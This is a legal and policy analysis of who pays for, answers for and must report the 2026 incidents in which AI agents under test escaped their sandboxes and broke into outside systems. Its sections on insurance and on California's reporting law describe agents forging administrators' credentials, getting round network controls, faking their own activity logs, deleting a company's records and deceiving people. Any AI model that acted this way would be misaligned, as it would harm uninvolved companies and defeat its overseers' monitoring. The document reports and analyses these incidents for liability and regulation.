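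The case could fail on **damage**. Courts generally don't let victims recover purely financial losses caused by a stranger's negligence, partly because one accident can cause an almost endless chain of such losses. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak drove residents out of the area. The businesses couldn't recover their lost income because they had suffered no injury or property damage.

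The vendor's costs for investigators, staff time and new credentials look like the same type of loss. The vendor could argue that the model invaded its property, but courts disagree about whether data is property for this purpose, and Anthropic has not reported that the model altered or deleted anything in the database. There is also an exception when the defendant and victim have a special relationship, but it is hard to see one between Anthropic and a company it had never heard of.

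| Step | Facts that help the vendor | Facts that help Anthropic | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Anthropic set a model to hack with its filters off | The model did not know who would install the package | Met, unless the loss is purely financial |
| Breach | Open connection, no live alarm, over a thousand actions to intervene | A contractor built the environment, and nobody knew about the connection | Probably met |
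| Causation | No connection, no upload | The vendor's scanner exposed its own credentials | Met, with a reduced award |
| Damage | The model entered a live database | No reported deletion or physical damage | Doubtful |

The owners of the other 14 systems have an even weaker case, because a negligence claim requires harm. Their systems apparently ran the package in isolated environments built for that purpose, so it probably did no damage.

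The company that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked is in a better position because the model deleted some of the company's records. Destroying data is closer to physical damage than copying it is, and the cost of restoring it can be measured. Hugging Face's position is somewhere in between. It had to rebuild the machines on which the agents installed software, but much of the rest of its loss was staff time.

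Victims also have difficulty getting evidence. Lowenstein Sandler notes that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, the party that caused the incident held the main record of it. A court can order a developer to hand over transcripts and internal messages after a suit begins, but the victim first has to learn that it was attacked and by whom.

### The private claim under the CFAA

The CFAA lets victims avoid the rule on financial loss. Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue for compensation and an injunction if the case involves one of several kinds of harm listed in the act, usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

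That threshold is low for a company. The statute counts the reasonable cost of responding to an attack, assessing the damage and restoring systems, as well as revenue lost because a service went down. If three engineers each spend 40 hours on the response at $100 an hour, that alone costs $12,000. Hugging Face must have passed $5,000 almost immediately, but a small website that an agent disrupted for an afternoon might not reach it.

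Intent is much harder to prove. *AI Gone Rogue*, an August alert for the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), raises the question of whether a company could be liable under the CFAA when the intruder is an autonomous agent. A private plaintiff has to prove the same intentional access that a prosecutor would, though not malice or profit, as Above the Law notes. The civil standard of proof makes intent easier to prove, but only where there is some evidence of it.

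Congress also expressly barred victims from suing under the CFAA over the negligent design of software. California's anti-hacking statute has no $5,000 threshold and would let Hugging Face recover the cost of checking its systems, but it too requires the defendant to have acted knowingly.

Even when a person deliberately sent the agent, few victims will collect anything, as such attackers are usually anonymous, abroad, or broke.

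### Liability without carelessness

The law holds people liable for the harm some activities cause, no matter how careful they were. This is called strict liability. For example, someone who keeps a tiger generally has to pay if it escapes and mauls a neighbour, even if the cage was well built.

Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, also used the tiger analogy when he spoke to Tucker. He said that an owner who "didn't put a lock on the cage" is responsible for what the tiger does, though he wasn't sure that AI models are tigers. His argument is about negligence, because it faults the owner for not locking the cage. Under strict liability, the owner would be responsible even if the cage had a lock.

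Dogs may be a closer comparison. Under the traditional common-law rule, which many US states have replaced with stricter statutes, a dog's owner was strictly liable only after learning that that particular dog was dangerous. By the same reasoning, a developer might avoid strict liability the first time a model broke out of a test, but not if the developer ran the same model again.

Courts also apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. They look mainly at whether the activity remains highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. Running hundreds of hacking agents without safeguards is uncommon. But Anthropic says properly sealed environments would have prevented all of its incidents, which suggests reasonable care is enough to control the danger. The argument for strict liability is stronger against OpenAI,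 because its agents found previously unknown flaws in the barrier, though simpler precautions would have limited that attack too.

The best argument for strict liability is that it would discourage tests whose risk to others outweighs their value. Under negligence, a developer that takes every reasonable precaution pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to consider them when deciding how much to test. Suppose one test run in 20,000 still breaks into a stranger's system, at an average cost of $500,000. Each run then imposes an expected cost of $25 on other people. Under strict liability the developer would pay that $25, so it would drop runs that aren't worth the extra cost. Victims also wouldn't have to argue about what counts as reasonable care with a developer that knows far more about the field than they do.

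One objection to strict liability is that it would discourage safety testing. The 2026 accidents mostly happened while developers and governments were testing how dangerous models were, and a developer that feared liability might test less and release a model it understood poorly. This objection would be hard to answer if strict liability covered only tests, so the rule should cover released models too. A developer that skipped tests would then face larger bills later, because many more people would be using its model.

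The more serious objection is that strict liability could discourage developers from disclosing incidents. Two of the companies whose systems Anthropic's models entered had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Under strict liability, telling them would come close to admitting liability. Developers can already see the risk, since LASST drew much of its complaint from OpenAI's technical report and the independent investigation that OpenAI had invited. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce the incentive to stay quiet, but only if someone could detect violations.

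The harm is also difficult to price. Hugging Face's $100 million request was a proposal for building defences, not an estimate of its losses. Nobody has published an estimate of what a company loses when an intruder copies its private code and, as far as anyone can tell, does nothing with it. Courts need to set damages high enough that developers don't treat them as a minor expense, but not so high that useful tests stop. Negligence cases have the same problem, but the result depends more on the amount of damages under strict liability.

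Even if a court accepted the analogy, it might not help most of the 2026 victims. American courts have largely limited strict liability for animals and dangerous activities to physical harm, so a company with only financial losses would face the same barrier as in a negligence claim. Legislators could remove that barrier. They could also protect developers from liability, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he opposes a "liability exemption — which is what they are asking for".

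### Product liability

The maker of a defective product can be liable to people the product injures, including bystanders, without proof that the maker was careless. American courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as a product, though that is changing. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI over alleged defects in its app.

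These rules fit the test incidents poorly. They apply to companies that sell or otherwise distribute a product, and OpenAI never distributed the prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Product claims also generally exclude purely financial loss.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, in force since December 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, although a substantial modification, such as a major software update, can bring them under the new rules.

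The directive also makes cases easier to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Both provisions could matter a great deal when only the developer has a record of what an agent did.

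An unreleased model under internal test probably falls outside the directive. "Placing on the market" means first supplying the product in the EU as part of a business. "Putting into service" means first using it there as part of a business, when nobody has supplied it before. A manufacturer that has done neither has a defence. A developer that tests a prototype in California has neither supplied nor used it in the EU, even if the agent attacks a server in Paris. If the developer ran the test in Paris, a claimant could argue that this put the model into service, but a court might well treat the test as research that comes before any such use.

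GPT-5.6 Sol is a less clear case because it was already on sale when OpenAI tested it with reduced safeguards. The new directive does not cover it because it reached the market too early. Even for a later model, a claimant would have to show that the product was defective, and a fault that appeared only after the developer removed safeguards might not count as a defect.

The directive would not have helped Hugging Face anyway. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover property or data used only for professional purposes, and a privacy violation or purely financial loss is not enough by itself. If a newly released agent erased someone's family photographs, they could claim the cost of recovering them, but they could not claim if the agent only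 read their medical records.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. A company hacked by an AI agent in Europe therefore still depends mostly on national negligence law.

### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that the law on liability for autonomous AI is unsettled. On 10 November, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. The nonprofits' complaint against the five developers cites a passage in the S-1 about "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident". According to the complaint, Anthropic said the harm could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

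The warning could hurt Anthropic in court, because a plaintiff in a negligence case has to show that harm was foreseeable, and Anthropic has now described in writing a much worse accident than any it has had. But companies list almost every conceivable danger in these filings, partly so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned, so the warning doesn't mean that Anthropic expects to lose a lawsuit, let alone that it accepts liability for its models' break-ins.

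## How is responsibility divided among developer, tester, supplier and user?

Whoever controls an agent's network, safeguards and off switch usually bears most of the responsibility for what it does. In the 2026 tests, one organisation sometimes controlled all three and sometimes shared control with another. Developers' contracts leave customers with most of the risk of everyday use, and software makers have rarely had to pay for the flaws that agents exploit. Insurers cover some of the losses but are still working out which ones.

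### Four arrangements

OpenAI alone controlled its test. It ran ExploitGym on its own machines, decided which safeguards to remove and set the limits on internet access. Its on-call staff could have stopped the run on 27 June but advised that there was no need. OpenAI has taken charge of the repairs and called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, but it rejects LASST's lawsuit.

In *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, Werner rejects the excuse that the AI acted on its own. He argues that nobody would accept it from a bank whose fraud-detection software accidentally froze every customer's account. He lists three decisions for which people are accountable: building an autonomous system, testing it with fewer constraints, and failing to contain it. Failing to contain the system isn't itself a decision, but OpenAI did decide to let the June test continue.

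Anthropic and Irregular each controlled part of the tests. Irregular built the test environment and unintentionally left the internet connection open. Anthropic removed the usual filters and wrote the prompt telling Claude that it had no internet access. Neither company checked that the prompt matched the network Irregular had configured. Either could have stopped the tests, and both did once they knew about the problem, but nobody was watching live.

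The companies describe the mistake differently. Anthropic calls it a "misunderstanding" between the two and says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic is following the engineering custom of the blameless postmortem, a review that looks for causes instead of culprits, so its "as if" wording is not a legal admission. Meta blames its contractor. *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* quotes the company's statement to CBS News, which attributes the internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Meta is probably right about the immediate cause, but it chose the tester and supplied the model.

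Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions and agree on them with its customers. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees with outside testers on isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. Both plans suggest that the earlier agreements were too loose.

A victim would not have to work out each party's exact share of responsibility before suing. Under American law, a company is usually not liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor it hires, but there are exceptions for especially dangerous work and for carelessness in choosing or supervising the contractor. A hacking test with the filters off could well fall under one of these exceptions. In California, defendants who jointly cause a financial loss can each owe the victim the full amount, and then settle their shares between themselves. The Record asked Irregular and its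 three known clients whether any victim was considering legal action, and none of them answered (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

AISI ran other companies' models but controlled the rest of the test. It opened the internet connection, switched off the developers' filters with their permission, and could stop the runs. It has accepted responsibility more plainly than the companies have, and Martin praises it for treating the agent as its own. Anthropic and OpenAI still had some control, because they could have set conditions when they allowed AISI to switch off their filters.

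In the last arrangement, a person downloads an agent program and runs it at home or at work. OpenClaw, one of the free programs used in the Taiwan attack, can run commands and manage tasks on its user's behalf. The user chooses the machine, the permissions and the model, and can switch the program off. Its developers control very little after the download.

The model's developer may still have some control if it hosts the model that the program uses. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users*, Anthropic stopped people from connecting such agents through consumer subscriptions in February 2026 and told them to use API keys, the credentials it issues for software. Requiring API keys doesn't let Anthropic see what else the agent can reach on a user's machine.

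| Arrangement | Network | Safeguards | Power to stop | Who accepted responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI testing its own models | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, for the repairs but not for the claims in LASST's lawsuit |
| Anthropic or Meta with Irregular | Irregular | The developer | Both | Anthropic, for the fixes; Irregular, for its setup errors; Meta blamed Irregular |
| AISI testing others' models | AISI | AISI, with the developers' permission | AISI | AISI |
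| A person running a free agent program | The person | The person, plus the developer of any hosted model | The person; a hosted model's developer can close the account | Nobody, in the Taiwan attack |

### Why responsibility follows control

Martin starts from the principle that somebody owns every agent and answers for what it does. He compares owners to parents, who in most countries are responsible if they set no boundaries for a badly behaved child. The comparison supports control as the basis for responsibility better than it supports ownership, because under common law parents are generally liable for failing to supervise a child properly rather than simply for being parents.

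An economic argument also supports looking at who had control. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Irregular could have tested its network connections at little cost, whereas the real company that shared a name with its fictional target did not know about the test. Making that company bear the loss might encourage it to fix its website, but would do nothing else to prevent the next accident.

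Business leaders disagree about how much responsibility developers bear when a criminal uses a commercial model. InternetUA's *Компанії сперечаються, хто має платити за збитки від AI-атак* (2026) reports on a conference where the head of Kraft Heinz said that model developers should bear more responsibility, though he didn't specify who should pay. The head of UPS replied in effect that companies must also protect the data they collect. A Google representative compared AI developers to computer makers, whose machines criminals also use.

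Google's comparison is partly fair, since computer makers and AI developers both sell general-purpose tools. But unlike a computer maker, the developer of a hosted model can often see what its customers are doing and cut off their access, so it has more opportunity to prevent harm. The comparison doesn't apply when the developer itself runs the agent.

### Where nobody has full control

An open-weight model is difficult to fit into this scheme because the developer gives up most control over it on release. The developer can't close an account, add a filter to copies that people already have, or see an attack in progress. The person running the model has the control but may be impossible to find. The developer chose to publish the model, so it could reasonably be held responsible for testing the model beforehand and for dangers it knew about. Holding the developer responsible for every later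 use would probably end the publication of capable open models, such as the one that Hugging Face's investigators relied on when the commercial models refused.

When an outsider hijacks an agent, at least three parties have some control. The attacker writes the instructions, the operator decides what the agent can access, and the developer trains the model to resist malicious instructions. The attacker is the most to blame but usually the hardest to hold accountable. Suppose an operator lets an agent read email from strangers and also gives it the password to a customer database. The operator could have separated those two permissions in an afternoon, while the developer can't yet make any model refuse every malicious instruction. The operator should therefore bear most of the remaining responsibility, unless the developer had advertised the agent as safe for that use.

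Responsibility for flaws in another vendor's software can also shift over time. JFrog wrote Artifactory and was the only company that could properly fix it, but OpenAI decided to make it part of the barrier around its agents. JFrog could not have known that hundreds of agents would attack its product from inside a customer's network. OpenAI's staff knew from 27 June that agents were using the server as a way into the network, and OpenAI reported the first flaw to JFrog on 6 July. Whatever JFrog's initial share of the responsibility, OpenAI's grew when it resumed testing after learning how agents were using the server.

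Responsibility is harder to assign when agents delegate work to other agents. Unmitigated Risk's *AI Agent Security* warns that when one agent calls a second and the second calls a third, nobody may know which one made a decision. It recommends recording every handover. That would help investigators, but it wouldn't settle who should pay if a different company ran each agent.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that no precaution can fully remove, so courts should apply strict liability, as they do to other ultrahazardous activities. This approach would rely less on finding the person in control, but courts would still have to decide whose activity it was. That is easy for OpenAI's test but hard for a free program running on someone else's model.

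### What the developers' contracts provide

Developers' terms of service put responsibility for agents mainly on customers. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make people who use its personal agents, called dots, "responsible for actions they take" and require them to give clear instructions, set limits and review what the agents do. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make a business customer responsible for "all activity under its account" and leave the customer to judge when a person should review the model's output. xAI's enterprise terms have a similar clause about accounts.

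Read literally, Anthropic's clause would make the owners of stolen keys answerable to Anthropic for activity on those keys, such as the month-long campaign run by the French-speaking activist described earlier. It would not make the owners liable to the activist's victims, who are not parties to the contract.

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. Anthropic indemnifies paying customers, but only against intellectual-property claims, such as a publisher's complaint that Claude copied a book. If an agent breaks into a stranger's server and the stranger sues the customer, the indemnity doesn't apply. The indemnity in OpenAI's service terms also concerns intellectual property. It excludes beta services and lapses if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

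Anthropic's customers must in turn defend the company against third-party claims related to their inputs or to use that breaks its rules. "Inputs" includes anything a customer submits to the model, so Anthropic could argue that a claim over an agent's break-in relates to the customer's request, even an innocent one. The customer could answer that the model's behaviour caused the break-in. The customer's obligation excludes claims to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's own violations of law.

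Anthropic also caps its liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. The cap covers negligence and strict product liability, and the terms also exclude lost revenue and lost data. Suppose a company paid $50,000 in a year and lost $2 million when an agent wiped its database. It could recover at most $50,000, and perhaps nothing because the terms exclude lost data. The cap protects the customer too, but it doesn't apply to indemnities, so a customer that had to defend Anthropic could owe far more than its annual fees.

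OpenAI's limit appears to be similar. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-generated summary, puts the maximum at what the customer paid in the past twelve months. Large customers can often negotiate better terms.

Courts won't enforce every contractual limit on damages. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers outside Europe, and in 2025 the state's Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. This rule would rarely help a customer after an agent's accident, because the customer would have to show that Anthropic itself acted wilfully.

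Telling users to check an AI's output may not protect its developer from liability to other people. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check them. The court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. The argument for liability is weaker for a developer whose agent acts on a customer's request, since Google publishes its summaries itself.

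These contracts only partly match responsibility to control. Customers choose the task and the permissions, so they should answer for giving an agent access it doesn't need. But they can't inspect the training or predict that an agent asked for government statistics will guess a password. The developer can correct that behavior once for all customers, who would otherwise each have to watch every run. A fairer contract would make customers responsible for their permissions and instructions, and the developer responsible for attacks that these didn't call for.

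### Why software makers rarely pay for flaws

Software makers have limited their liability in their licences for decades, and courts have generally enforced those limits. In one case, a construction company used faulty software to prepare a bid that came out $1.95 million too low. The licence limited damages to the price paid for the software, and Washington State's Supreme Court upheld that limit in 2000.

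This tolerance exists partly because no one knows how to write a large program without flaws, so courts lack an obvious standard of care. A break-in also usually has other causes, such as the attacker and a customer who didn't install a patch. Many widely used components come from unpaid volunteers, who might stop publishing if they could be sued. The rule against recovering purely financial losses also blocks many negligence claims.

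Critics answer that the maker is often the only party that can prevent a flaw, but has little reason to spend money on this while its customers bear the losses. The policy that follows from this criticism, *secure by design*, is that makers should build security into their products and ship them with safe settings, instead of expecting customers to add protection later. The US government's 2024 pledge on secure design was voluntary. In 2023 the Biden administration had proposed making software companies liable for insecure products, but no such law had passed when it left office.

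The European Union has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act. Apart from reporting duties that began in September 2026, its main rules apply from 11 December 2027. Makers of software and connected devices will have to:

- sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings;
- check the components they take from other suppliers;
- test their products regularly and fix flaws without delay;
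- provide free security updates for as long as people can expect to use the product, normally at least five years.

Authorities can fine a maker up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The act would have had a limited effect on the Artifactory case, even if it had applied. Selling a product that contains a zero-day doesn't break the rule on known flaws. JFrog would have had to show that it tested the product properly and fixed the flaws once OpenAI reported them. Regular testing may become a demanding standard, since models can now find flaws that human reviewers missed for years. A maker that never runs such a model on its own code will find it harder to argue that it was careful.

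The act does even less about an agent that attacks other people. An agent program sold for download would count as a product, but the most relevant rule only requires makers to minimise their products' effect on the availability of other systems. That could cover an agent that floods a website with requests, but hardly one that copies a database without disrupting service. The act does not cover a model that its developer only tests internally, because the model is not on the market, and it exempts volunteers who give software away outside any business. It also gives victims no right to compensation.

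### How insurers treat the losses

A victim may collect from its insurer long before a court decides who was responsible. A typical cyber policy covers lost business and the cost of investigating a break-in and restoring data, and it may also cover claims that others bring against the victim. InternetUA reports that insurers think AI attacks could trigger this cover, while companies are still clarifying how existing policies apply.

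A company in Hugging Face's position has the easier insurance claim. An outsider entered its systems without permission, which cyber policies are meant to cover. It makes little difference whether the intruder was a person or a program. An insurer that pays the claim can usually sue the negligent party in the victim's place. The insurer would have less reason than Hugging Face to worry about its relationship with OpenAI, so some of the first negligence suits over agents may come from insurers.

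The organisation running the agent has a harder time claiming on its insurance. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) begins with a coding agent that deleted live databases at PocketOS Software in April. If an agent uses access that the company gave it, a cyber insurer can argue that nobody broke in. A general liability insurer can say that its policy covers injury and physical damage, not data. Insurance for professional mistakes may pay when a customer sues, but it may not cover the company's own loss.

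In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, Zorz (2026) interviews a lawyer at Reed Smith about other, less obvious gaps in insurance cover, for vendor outages and for models that fail over time. Gradual failures are difficult for insurers because policies usually cover a fixed period, so the insurer has to determine when the loss began. For example, an agent that has been overstepping its permissions for eight months may have started doing so under the previous year's policy.

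Some insurers are excluding AI from their policies instead of clarifying how the policies cover it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Companies that rely on agents may therefore have to buy separate cover, and insurers may ask for controls such as limited permissions and live monitoring before selling it.

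Attacks are also becoming cheap. InternetUA describes an attacker who used commercial models to hack more than a hundred corporate websites for perhaps a few tens of dollars per successful break-in. Insurers can cope with frequent losses by raising premiums, provided the losses are fairly independent.

Losses from agents may not be independent, because so many companies use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will rarely pay more than $20 million. If they all come from one fault in a model that every company uses, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $10 million a year, but an insurer with $100 million in reserve would go bankrupt in the year the fault occurred. It would have to limit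 its total payments for any one model's failure, which would leave the insured companies with much of the loss.

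## Who must be told about an incident, and how soon?

A developer whose agent breaks into another company usually has no clear legal duty to tell anyone, unless people are hurt or the damage is enormous. The public knows about the 2026 incidents mainly because developers chose to disclose them or because victims and outside researchers found them. Some laws require AI developers to report incidents to government offices, but those laws don't require a developer to warn the company its agent entered.

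### Four audiences

The victim needs details quickly because stolen credentials work until somebody replaces them. If the victim hasn't noticed the intrusion, the developer's message may be its only warning. Anthropic contacted its first three victims on 27 July, three days after it found the cases, and was still trying to reach one of them when it published on 30 July.

The maker of the flawed software needs the technical details in private, since publishing a flaw before a fix exists helps other attackers. OpenAI told JFrog about the first Artifactory flaw on 6 July, a day after its responders found the server compromised, and JFrog released a fix on 27 July. Security researchers often give a maker 90 days before they publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, allows only seven days when attackers are already using the flaw, so JFrog's three weeks was slow by that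 standard.

Authorities can compare reports from several companies. Irregular's open internet connection affected tests of Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's models, but each developer could see only its own tests. Hugging Face went to law enforcement before it knew whose agents had attacked it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

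Telling the public also informs customers, investors and, most usefully, other developers. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI's announcement. A confidential report from OpenAI to a government office might not have prompted that search.

### How long disclosure took

| Case | Began | Operator found out | Public found out | Time from start to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
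| Hugging Face attack | 11 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 5 days; 10 days until OpenAI named itself |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April (the earliest) | 24 July | 30 July | About three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | September | About eight months |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August | 10 days |
| First Artifactory flaw | 26 June | 5 July | 27 July, with JFrog's fix | 31 days |
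| Medicare portal | 18 June | Not published | 24 September | 98 days |
| RubyGems | May | Not published | September, from outside researchers | About four months |
| German wiki | 11 May | Weeks before publication | 4 September, from outside researchers | 116 days |

Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest of its first three cases, but only six days to publish them. AISI published seven days after its alarm, on a date Anthropic gives as 4 August. A legal deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would hardly have changed either case, and a duty to check test records regularly would have done more.

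OpenAI's record is worse in the incidents it knew about. Its officials had known about the German wiki for weeks before the researchers published. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI did not disclose the wiki or the RubyGems case until outsiders uncovered them, and that it probably had no legal duty to do so. According to Information Age, OpenAI did not contact the Australian government about the Medicare case until September.

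Fast disclosure can leave out important details. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that OpenAI's first statement about the Hugging Face breach left out what data the agents had reached, how long they had had access, and which software they had exploited. Four days later, Hugging Face's chief executive was still asking for the details of the hack so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its full report a month after that.

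Anthropic blames haste for two mistakes in its July account. It missed a fourth incident and made overconfident claims about what Claude believed. But its victims were better off with an imperfect warning in July than with a polished one in September. A developer can report within days what its agent touched and explain the agent's behavior later.

### The reporting duties

Several laws require somebody to report some incidents. They differ mostly in who has to report and how bad the incident must be.

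| Law | Who reports to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | AI developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Not reportable, according to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | AI developer to the state | Much the same | 72 hours | Probably not reportable |
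| EU AI Act | Developer of the most capable models to the EU's AI Office | "Serious incident" | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets five days for serious cyberattacks | Arguable |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, from September 2026 | Product maker to national and EU cybersecurity bodies | A flaw that a malicious actor is exploiting | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 | Too early; otherwise arguable for JFrog |
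| US securities rules | Listed company to investors | Material incident affecting its own systems | Four business days after judging it material | Not reportable |
| California's data-breach law | Owner of the data to the people affected | Theft of certain unencrypted personal information | 30 days | No published evidence of such a theft |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisation holding the data to its regulator | Breach of personal data that puts people at risk | 72 hours | Depends on the data |

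### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to catch only the largest. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), in an online archive of AI laws, gives four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody accesses, changes or steals the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and a person dies or is injured;
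- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that one incident contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage;
- the developer loses control of the model, and a person dies or is injured;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack does not meet the first three. Nobody was hurt, and even the $100 million in computing power that Hugging Face asked for is only a tenth of the damage threshold. The law lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and that describes this attack well, but the harm still has to reach that threshold.

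The fourth is much closer. The agents forged administrators' credentials and repeatedly got round OpenAI's network controls, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they faked parts of their own activity logs. The law's exclusion covers only deception within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of assigned targets, not deception of OpenAI. KQED therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

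A better argument against a duty to report is that the deception did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Reasonable people could disagree about that, but the developer judges it first. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

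The same wording excludes the worst conduct in AISI's tests, in which Mythos 5 deceived a programmer and a student, because the law covers only deception of the developer.

The threshold for reporting an incident matters more than the deadlines. If the attack had been reportable, the deadline, counted from the day OpenAI made the connection, would have been 23 July under New York's 72-hour rule and 4 August under California's law. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July, before either date.

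The public also learns very little from a report under SB 53. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymised, combined information once a year. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that members of the public can file reports through the same confidential portal as developers. Hugging Face could therefore have filed one itself, but the office only has to review reports from developers.

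Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The summaries could reveal problems that fall below the threshold for reporting an incident, if the developer considers those problems worth assessing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

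New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three. According to Newsroom America, the New York and Illinois laws also limit mandatory reports to critical safety incidents, so the same problem would arise there with the Hugging Face attack. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028, which might reveal incidents that a developer missed or chose not to report.

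OpenAI has asked California to widen SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and conduct that could both get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify. The failed attack on RubyGems might too, because the proposal covers conduct that "could" do these things. The German wiki incident would not, because anyone was allowed to edit the wiki. The message board that OpenAI's agents built in May would not qualify either, because it involved only OpenAI's own controls, so the state would still not have been told about the early warnings.

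SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, came closer to covering such warnings. It would have given developers 72 hours to report events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

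### The European rules

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The threshold is much lower than California's because the act sets no minimum number of victims or dollar amount. Stolen source code and credentials might count as serious harm to property, though the act doesn't specify this.

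The act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. That exemption probably covers the prototype that carried out most of the attack. The case for exempting GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran code on one of Hugging Face's workers, is weaker because that model was already on sale. OpenAI could answer that it was testing a version with reduced safeguards that no customer could buy. If the duty did apply, the voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed would have called for a first report by 25 July.

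The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, too late to cover the Artifactory flaws. Had they applied, JFrog would have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers were using a flaw, and add details within another two days. It would also have had to inform affected users, who in July kept running vulnerable servers for three weeks.

However, the duty applies only when a "malicious actor" has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. OpenAI owned the server and had not given its agents permission to take it over, but it is unclear whether software pursuing a test score counts as a malicious actor. A maker wanting to avoid reporting could argue that OpenAI had merely found the flaw during testing. The EU should settle this soon, because criminals can use agents to find the same flaws that a company's agents find by accident.

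### Securities and data-breach rules

US securities rules protect investors, so they require listed companies to disclose only incidents that are material and endanger their own systems or data. Hugging Face and OpenAI were private in July, so the rules did not cover them. Meta and Google are listed, but an agent that breaks into someone else's website does not endanger its developer's data, and the cost of such an incident is trivial for companies of their size.

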